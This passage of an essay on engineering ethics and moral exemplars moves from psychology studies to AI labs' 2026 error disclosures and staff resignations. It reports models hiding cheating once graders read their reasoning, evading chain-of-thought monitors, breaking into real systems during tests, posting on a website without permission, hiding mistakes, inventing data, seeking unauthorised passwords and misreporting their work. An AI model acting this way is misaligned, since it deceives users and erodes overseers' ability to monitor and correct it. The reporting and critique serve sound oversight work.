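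Six weeks later, 54 of the students reported how much they had volunteered in the past month, and the researchers checked the organisations they named. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison of change in volunteering | d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable stories against news | 0.73 | Yes |
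| Attainable against extraordinary stories | 0.65 | No (p = 0.17) |
| Extraordinary stories against news | 0.32 | No |

The comparison in the paper's title was therefore not significant in the main test, although a second analysis, of whether students had volunteered at all, did favour the attainable stories. There is no sign that the extraordinary stories put students off. Both story groups also wrote letters urging friends to volunteer, and the news group did not, so the letters may explain part of the significant difference from the news group.

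The second experiment involved 107 pupils aged 14, in four classes at a Seoul middle school. Two classes spent 45 minutes a week for eight weeks discussing good people they knew, such as relatives, friends and teachers, while the other two discussed figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King. Twelve weeks after a first survey, the pupils who had discussed people they knew reported more volunteering than the others (an effect equivalent to a d of about 0.44), but they were no more likely to say they intended to volunteer in future.

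Han and colleagues assigned four whole classes to two conditions, two to each, which can be done in only six ways. Even if the lessons made no difference, the two classes that volunteered more had a one in six chance of both being in the personal group. The lessons also differed in content. Pupils in the personal group often praised donating and volunteering, which was the behaviour the researchers measured, while a group in the other condition chose a cardinal who had devoted his life to democracy and human rights. Because every class studied exemplars of some kind, the experiment cannot show whether studying historic figures did any good.

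Together, the two experiments give moderate reason to think that a nearby, manageable example can prompt people to volunteer. They are much weaker evidence that examples lead people to disclose their own errors or resist institutional pressure, because tutoring children for an hour a week doesn't put anyone's career at risk or require defying a manager.

### When a refusal feels like a reproach

Exemplars of resistance may even provoke dislike. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) asked people to judge someone who had refused, on principle, to do what they themselves had just done. Reinhart (2017) describes the main task in *Resenting moral rebels*. Participants read descriptions of three burglary suspects, which pointed to the only black man, and chose the likeliest culprit. They then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either made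 the same choice or refused to choose because the exercise was offensive.

*Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review from Replication Index, gives the figures for all four original studies and a later replication. A positive d in the table means that people who had gone along with the task preferred another person who had gone along over one who had refused.

| Study | People analysed | Task | d |
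|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Speech against one's own views | 1.19 |
| 2 | 49 | Burglary suspects | 0.71 (not significant) |
| 3 | 117, all men | Burglary suspects | 0.61 |
| 4 | 67 | Burglary suspects | 0.96 |
| 2015 replication | 75, online | Burglary suspects | About 0.5 (not significant) |

People who had only watched tended instead to prefer the person who refused, though this preference was significant only in the first study. Monin and colleagues concluded that refusal feels like a reproach to those who complied. In the fourth study, the dislike of the refuser disappeared among people who had first written about living up to an important value, apparently because they felt less threatened.

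A project that repeated 100 psychology studies included this replication and counted it as a failure. Bressan (2019) disputes that verdict in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*. The essay meant to boost people's self-respect had a median length of 112 words in the original laboratory study but only 29 online. Participants were supposed to judge a peer, but the median age gap was 15 years. Replication Index accepts some of these complaints but also criticizes the original study, suspecting selective reporting because so many of its results were barely significant.

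FORRT's replication database entry *The rejection of moral rebels* lists two failed replications. The second comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), which collected student projects from Stanford and notes that four of them were also part of the 2015 project. The person who ran the 2015 replication was at Stanford, so the two failures may be the same study.

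Better support comes from a different setting. Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen (2018), in *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, told people about grocery shops that use no packaging. They asked half of them to sign a petition for more such shops, and most declined. Everyone then read about Tim, a student who had signed either for the environment or to save money. Among the 214 people analysed, those who had declined liked Tim less if he had signed for the environment than if he had signed to save money (d = 0.59), while those who had not been asked liked him more if he had signed for the environment (d = 0.76). But their liking for him produced at most a statistically insignificant trend towards wanting to use the shops, which fits the worry that people can admire someone without acting on it.

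If this pattern is real, students' reactions in class overstate how well people respond to exemplars. Students who hear about Boisjoly have never approved engineering work they were uneasy about, so they can admire him without thinking less of themselves. A few years later some of them will have done so, and a colleague who refuses may seem to be accusing them. Reactions at work need not be hostile, though. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that earlier research on organisations is mixed, since an objection can also remind colleagues of values they share.

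### Whom engineering students admire

The students Carter and Claussen interviewed mostly had attainable exemplars already. Personal acquaintances made up 58.8% of the people named in the first year and 56.3% in the fourth, though by then the share of relatives had fallen to match the share of people from working life.

The researchers interviewed 19 of the participants again after graduation, when they had started jobs or further study. Relatives were still the largest group, at 23.8%, but co-workers had become much more common than in the first year. This round is harder to compare with the others because the interviewers this time asked for someone the participant knew personally, and because with 19 people one answer moves a percentage by about five points.

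Students and textbooks may also favour different kinds of character. About four in five of the fourth-year students described their exemplar as highly agreeable. Agreeableness includes care for others, which Kelsey and LeMessurier showed, but agreeable people seem less likely to argue with NASA's managers as McDonald did. Women made up 16.5% of the exemplars named in the first year and 9.4% in the fourth.

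Teachers can keep using the famous cases, since Han and colleagues found no evidence that remote exemplars do harm, but they could emphasize actions that a new engineer could soon copy. LeMessurier returned a student's telephone call within half an hour. Kelsey wrote down exactly which evidence was missing, and did so again each time the company came back. Local engineers could provide more examples on this scale, and the designer of the window washers' belt is probably a better model for most students than someone who saved a skyscraper. If graduates increasingly look to the people they work with, a first supervisor's conduct may matter more than lectures. In *Virtue Ethics, Positive Psychology, and a New Model*, Han (2015) also proposes that science and engineering students take part in moral activity as well as hear about models.

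### The charge of individualism

Heroic stories can also mislead students about why things go wrong. William Lynch and Ronald Kline argued in 2000 that engineering ethics courses dwell on brave engineers confronting management and neglect the everyday practices that lead an organisation to accept a risk. They drew on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's history of the Challenger decision. Vaughan found that over several years of flights, engineers and managers had come to treat O-ring damage as normal, without thinking that they were breaking any rules. A student who studies only the teleconference before the launch will look for someone to blame and overlook how the damage came to be accepted.

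In 2011, Eddie Conlon and Henk Zandvoort widened the criticism by objecting that engineering ethics presents problems as choices for individual engineers, although employers, markets and laws limit what an engineer can choose. If those limits often prevent engineers from putting the public first, courage is a poor remedy, and engineers may do more good by acting together to change the rules. The thalidomide affair partly supports this view, because it led to a 1962 US law under which a new drug could no longer go on sale just because a reviewer had not objected within sixty days.

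Teachers can reply that exemplars and institutions belong in the same lesson. Kelsey's story is hard to understand without the default rule and Smith's support. Institutions also need people to run them properly. The law required adequate evidence of safety, but a reviewer had to notice that Merrell's testimonials did not meet that standard.

This is a good reply to Lynch and Kline if teachers include the institutions. A lecturer with twenty minutes for Kelsey will probably drop the filing rules and keep the angry telephone calls. The reply is weaker against Conlon and Zandvoort, because a story about one person still leads students to ask what one person should do, however well the teacher fills in the background.

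### Conduct at work

None of these studies measured conduct at work. Han and colleagues measured real behaviour, but it was students' volunteering. Carter and Claussen followed some people into their first jobs, but asked them about the people they admired, not about their own conduct. They also say that researchers have struggled to identify ethics teaching that has much impact on engineers.

Some measures in engineering education reflect conduct much less directly than these. Van Tyne (2024), in *Evidence-Based Practice*, asked new engineering students to recall a decision influenced by what others would think of them, then classified the virtue involved. Competence falls under courage in the classification scheme, which came from research on companies' statements of their values, so a student who wore nicer clothes to look "more put together" was counted as an example of courage.

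A proper test would be difficult because serious dilemmas are rare. Suppose that a quarter of engineers who find a dangerous flaw report it, and that a course on exemplars would raise this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 330 engineers in each group who had found such a flaw. If only one engineer in ten found one during the study, researchers would have to follow about 3,300 in each group.

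Small errors are common enough to make a cheaper study possible. A large engineering firm could randomly assign some teams to training built around exemplars and others to its usual course, then count the mistakes and near misses each team reported. Researchers would also have to audit a sample of the work, since a team might report more mistakes simply because it had made more.

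## Have AI labs reported their own errors?

Two leading AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed many of their own errors in 2026. The closest parallel to Citicorp is a training mistake that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in April. Like LeMessurier's weak joints, the mistake was inside a finished product, where outsiders were very unlikely to find it. Nothing had visibly gone wrong, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet.

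### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

AI labs train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call each attempt an episode. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people and other models can read it to check on them. A lab that wants to rely on this check has to hide the chain of thought from the scorer.

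Suppose a model cannot solve a programming problem and writes in its reasoning that it will fake the result. A grader that sees only the answer may miss the cheating, while one that also reads the reasoning will give a low score. The model can then raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning that it cheats. Training rewards both equally. If the model learns not to mention the cheating, it continues to cheat and the lab loses its warning sign.

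Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic listed errors in its processes among the report's four core findings, with details on page 14, and admitted that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

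Anthropic did not explain how or when it found the error, which it had missed throughout the training of the two earlier models, one of which was already in testing in January 2026. It did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasoned, but thought the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The success rate in runs with long chains of thought had risen from about 0% in earlier models to 3.8%. Much else had changed between models, so the rise is weak evidence about the error's effect.

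The first disclosure turned out to be incomplete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes figures Anthropic published in August for the share of affected episodes, which was 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview had fallen, perhaps because Anthropic now counted only episodes it had trained on, but the list had grown by four models. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were gone before it discovered more. According to Mowshowitz, it also now thought the leaks had substantially damaged people's ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning.

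### Were the processes inadequate?

Before the August figures came out, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which cites two earlier cases. A separate technical error had exposed a much smaller number of chains of thought in Opus 4.6. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error. A lab that cannot carry out its own training plan may also get misleading results from its safety tests, and Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as labs hand more of the work to AI.

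Redwood guesses that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for instance by reading 100 random examples of what the scoring code received. If 8% of the examples were faulty, this check would miss them all only about 1 time in 4,000. But at 0.2%, the later figure for Opus 4.6, it would miss them about 82% of the time, and an auditor would need about 1,500 examples for a 95% chance of finding one. So Redwood seems right about Mythos Preview and too optimistic about Opus 4.6. Redwood also suggests altering the reasoning to see whether the score changes, a better test that software could run on a large scale.

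Redwood concedes that Anthropic's argument for the model's safety did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. It does not consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, and it thanks Anthropic for reporting them and encourages it to continue. Redwood could not have made its criticism without the disclosure. Such criticism could give a lab a reason to disclose less next time, but Anthropic went on to publish more.

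### OpenAI finds the same mistake

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from the graders. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect such grading automatically and, after running it over past training, found several affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Redwood's misjudgment was easy to make because only one company had published its failures at the time.

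OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Its graders gave about the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its report and added answers to the reviewers' most important questions before publishing. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion and estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

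The remaining concern is that the grading may have suppressed rare admissions. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that penalizes only those. The grader would then penalize about 15 attempts per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). OpenAI's measurements would not detect so small an effect, but training runs are so large that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed something like this at roughly 3%. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot narrow the estimate much. Redwood adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking it.

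### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August report revealed a longer lapse. Since May 2025 the company had used filters meant to stop its most capable models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 these filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people hired by outside vendors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors could not have screened out a malicious applicant.

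A single setting had caused the failure and had also switched off the logging that would have alerted a reviewer to the traffic. Anthropic later had a Claude model check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people test a model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the failure raised the real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

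The public learned of this about four months after Anthropic had closed the gap. During those months, anyone who relied on the company's first risk report, from February, was misinformed. Anthropic had published that report while the filters were off, because it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has now raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

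Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that it had misconfigured the filters meant to exclude from training any transcripts in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Nobody noticed for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered the error after 15 July, the last date the report was supposed to cover, but included it anyway. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as these but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

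Anthropic did not reveal quite everything in its report. The company gave one of its models access to internal documents, asked it to check a draft for omissions, and published the resulting criticism. One complaint was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. According to The Next Web, an independent trust set up to oversee Anthropic could have demanded an outside review of the report but had not done so.

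### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems on three occasions during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic noticed this only after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, which prompted Anthropic to search its old records. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in its own tests of a Claude model.

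A fourth case dated from January. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the case on 9 September. By then the company had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, notified everyone affected, and signed an agreement for METR to investigate.

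In September Anthropic also took back part of its July account. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and accepted that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In further experiments, researchers gave the model from the most serious case clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the models' reasoning as biased and their conduct as reckless. It conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims" about what they believed, and blamed its haste to disclose.

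I think the haste was justified, because the affected organisations needed to know quickly that someone had been in their systems, and an explanation of the models' reasoning could wait. Anthropic corrected its account within six weeks, whereas LeMessurier let Citicorp's account stand for seventeen years. Anthropic also deserves credit for making a correction that made its product look worse.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, had already acknowledged that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security. In a later document, Anthropic raised its official assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

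In October Anthropic reported some milder cases, including models working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

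### The incident OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI knew about one episode involving its AI agents and did not announce it. In the spring of 2026, the agents began leaving messages for one another on a nearly abandoned German website for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. According to a Reuters investigation summarised by CTech, OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI told Reuters it had acted in good faith, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* quotes its denial that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

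The rules came on 16 September, with reports of six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe cases in which models hid mistakes, invented data, looked for passwords they had no permission to use, or passed messages between training runs that should have been separate. The earliest incident was from the previous October.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will usually involve other organisations, go on a slower track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. The episode that led to the rules involved a German website that belonged to someone else, so it might well have had no firm deadline under them. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before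 an investigation ends, which would help if it became routine.

OpenAI gave a good reason for publishing in its announcement, which is that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). But the outside researchers had found their evidence without OpenAI's help. Fortune reported that within days they had found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

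### Who spoke, and who made them

The table compares how these errors became public.

| Error | How it came to light | When the public heard | Part that outsiders played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's graders saw reasoning | Anthropic has not explained | April 2026, after it had affected three models | None known |
| OpenAI's graders saw reasoning | Automated scan of past training | May 2026 | Redwood reviewed a draft |
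| Anthropic's biological filters were off | Anthropic discovered it | August 2026, four months after the gap closed | None known |
| Anthropic's models entered real systems | Searches of old transcripts | July and September 2026, up to eight months later | OpenAI's incident prompted the search, and work for METR exposed the fourth case |
| OpenAI's agents used a German website | OpenAI knew, but outsiders published first | September 2026, about four months after it began | Researchers and Reuters made it public |
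| OpenAI's six further incidents | OpenAI has not said how it found each one | September 2026, up to eleven months later | They followed the criticism over the website |

Neither company has said that the law required these disclosures. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards, so the company was acting voluntarily. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under a policy that it wrote and can change. Fortune (2026) reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the website episode proved the need for mandatory reporting. The episode at least shows why people want such a rule, because reporting was voluntary and OpenAI decided that the public did not need to know.

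No individual at either lab seems to have publicly taken responsibility for any of these errors. The companies write as "we", and Chen, who came closest, said only that there were "things internally that we can change and improve". LeMessurier, by contrast, told building department officials that his own office had made the mistake. But many teams help train a model, so there may often be no one person to blame, and reporting schemes for pilots and structural engineers leave names out on purpose.

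Anonymity also hides the people who behaved well. Somebody at Anthropic presumably noticed that the scoring code could see the reasoning, and somebody decided to disclose the error. Outsiders cannot tell whether disclosing it took courage or was routine. During work on the report that corrected the February rating, senior staff at Anthropic also disagreed over whether to raise another risk rating, and the public does not know who argued for what.

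OpenAI's new rules let an employee who wants to disclose an incident appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. Fried and Sabin mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further in one respect by letting employees share confidential information with the investigators, but it covers only one investigation and initially runs for eight weeks.

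## Who in AI labs has resisted pressure to go ahead?

The people who found and reported the labs' errors are mostly anonymous, but the public knows more about those who have tried to stop or slow the work. Some held back a model, some resigned and explained why, and others criticised the industry while still working in it.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety.

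GPT-6.1 Astra could finish difficult tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The two faults are more serious together, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the model overstepped.

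*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the fullest statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on describing its work to users. She also told the Associated Press that the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

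Her quoted remarks include no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. Doing worse than GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because that model had its own problems. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites test results that the UK AI Security Institute published on the same day. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

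Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the outcome, but OpenAI does not seem to have said who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for release. If managers wanted to launch and the researchers talked them out of it, the researchers succeeded at what Boisjoly had tried to do. If everyone agreed once the test results came in, OpenAI followed a sensible procedure, which is valuable but takes less courage.

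OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But the company still had other new products to sell. It released two cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) then reported the arrival of the next flagship in mid-November.

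That flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on it. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests are less informative when the model recognises them.

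OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that new instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Even so, OpenAI had cancelled one model partly because it misreported its work, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in one respect less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle may well be a milder fault than giving a false account. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have been much more honest than the cancelled model, but outsiders can't tell without the cancelled model's scores.

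### A company judging its own product

Unlike Merrell, which had to satisfy Kelsey's agency, OpenAI judged itself by a standard that it had written and could change. The closest equivalent in the thalidomide story would be Merrell deciding not to sell Kevadon after its own chemists objected.

Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision but thinks it negligent and naive to let any private company make it. The company with the best model has a strong financial reason to release it. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, a competitor can take advantage of the delay. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

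In August, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the plan, which showed how little say the government had. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models for such a reason. OpenAI released the model less than a month later.

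A company does have one advantage over an outside reviewer, because it can see all the evidence. Kelsey had to get most of hers from Merrell, while OpenAI's researchers could run the tests themselves and found the problem before any customer used the model. This is a good reason to want careful people inside a company as well as a regulator outside it.

Holding back a release also does not prevent harm done before release. Kelsey's refusals did not stop Merrell's trial tablets from injuring babies, and withholding a model from sale would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Jain seemed to accept this when she said development had to be safe both inside the company and after release. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

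The cancellation had fairly modest known effects. Customers never received a model less honest than the one they had, and they waited until November for a new flagship. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same underlying model while it worked on the faults.

### Refusing to sign on the way out

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, mainly forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes his worry that OpenAI was neglecting safety to develop models faster.

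OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to reveal that it existed, which made it very hard for the public to find out.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. In May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Press reports valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he admitted he was not yet sure what he would say. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

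On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements that referred to his disclosure, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

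OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former employees from theirs. More than 500 people may have signed the agreement. Anthropic removed similar terms and said it would not enforce the old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he could not have counted on keeping his equity. Like LeMessurier, he prepared for a loss, but he apparently kept the equity.

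In June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks. Five signatories still worked at the labs. Four of them, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name and still leads a research team there. The affair also influenced several laws and bills to protect whistleblowers.

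Kokotajlo's refusal led to more change than any of the other resignations described here, perhaps because it exposed a specific document that OpenAI could not easily defend and could withdraw with little difficulty. His larger complaint, that OpenAI was putting speed ahead of safety, was much harder to resolve.

### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Researchers have continued to leave the labs with public warnings. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports several departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in one week in February. Jacob Coxon's departure attracted particular attention in September because he had worked at both companies. Over three years, he had researched how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

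Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build self-improving AI first because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that most earlier public criticism by departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI.

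Coxon was objecting to the strategy of a whole industry, so no manager could have met his objection by changing one decision. Boisjoly, by contrast, could point to a particular seal and ask for a delay. Nobody has traced a change at Anthropic directly to Coxon's departure, although it prompted two senior colleagues to speak.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* in early October. Constantin (2026) summarises the essay in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works now that its models are so capable. He cited its failure to stop models going rogue during tests. He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought they could not take enough care while the company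 rushed from one launch to the next.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow, careful planning and layers of backup so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster. The layers give this protection only if they fail independently. Suppose a lab has three safeguards, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together about one time in a million. But if one wrong setting can switch off all three, the chance of losing them all is at least as high as the chance of getting that setting wrong. Anthropic's biological filters and the logging meant to back them up failed together in this way.

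The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand quite well how a reactor can fail, and because AI models, unlike reactors, have found ways out of their test environments. Robinson's advice seems most useful for the parts of a lab that resemble ordinary engineering, such as access controls and network connections. It is less clear what would serve as a backup for a model whose aims its developers cannot check.

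OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address part of Robinson's argument but not his complaint about the pace of launches, and the assurance about capability depends on OpenAI's own judgment of what it can manage. No one has yet shown that his resignation caused any of them.

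### Speaking while still employed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported part of Coxon's warning. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

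Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

The two posts made Coxon's account more credible, because a company can't dismiss the people it has put in charge of the problem nearly as easily as a departing employee, whom it can call disgruntled or poorly informed. The posts' estimates were not outlandish either. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI, though Hubinger's figure covers only ten years.

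A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade is about 1 in 95 each year. That is lower than the 1 in 55 that LeMessurier estimated for his tower with its damper running, and it rests on personal judgment rather than calculation, but it applies to everyone alive.

This raises the question of why Hubinger and Marks stay. The usual answer is that other companies would build the technology anyway, and that safety researchers can do more good inside a leading lab. If one researcher's work cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, it would do far more good than most careers. But employees at every lab can reason this way, and together they may keep the race going. Coxon seems to have decided that this was happening. The disagreement depends largely on whether the labs would slow down if enough people refused to work for them, which nobody has tested.

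It is hard to know how much courage the posts took. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most worried about safety, and AIWI notes that the company has explicitly said its confidentiality agreements cannot stop employees from reporting safety concerns. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a value approaching $2 trillion, and investors do not like to hear "we have no plan."

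Larger numbers of employees had already spoken out together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. A company can support that request more easily than an immediate halt. Signing together was also safer than speaking alone, since no lab could easily replace hundreds of researchers.

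The letter may have had some effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to growing concern among staff. But the incidents themselves gave the companies a strong reason to act, and the pauses were limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model work. Ten days later, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

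### Does resigning remove the careful people?

Critics of resignation point out that a lab loses the people most likely to object next time. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision supports this view, because it began with researchers who were still there to run the tests and raise concerns. Robinson's departure was clearly a loss of this kind, since he had led the work that helped outsiders see what OpenAI was doing. If cautious people leave one after another, their colleagues may also come to see caution as unusual.

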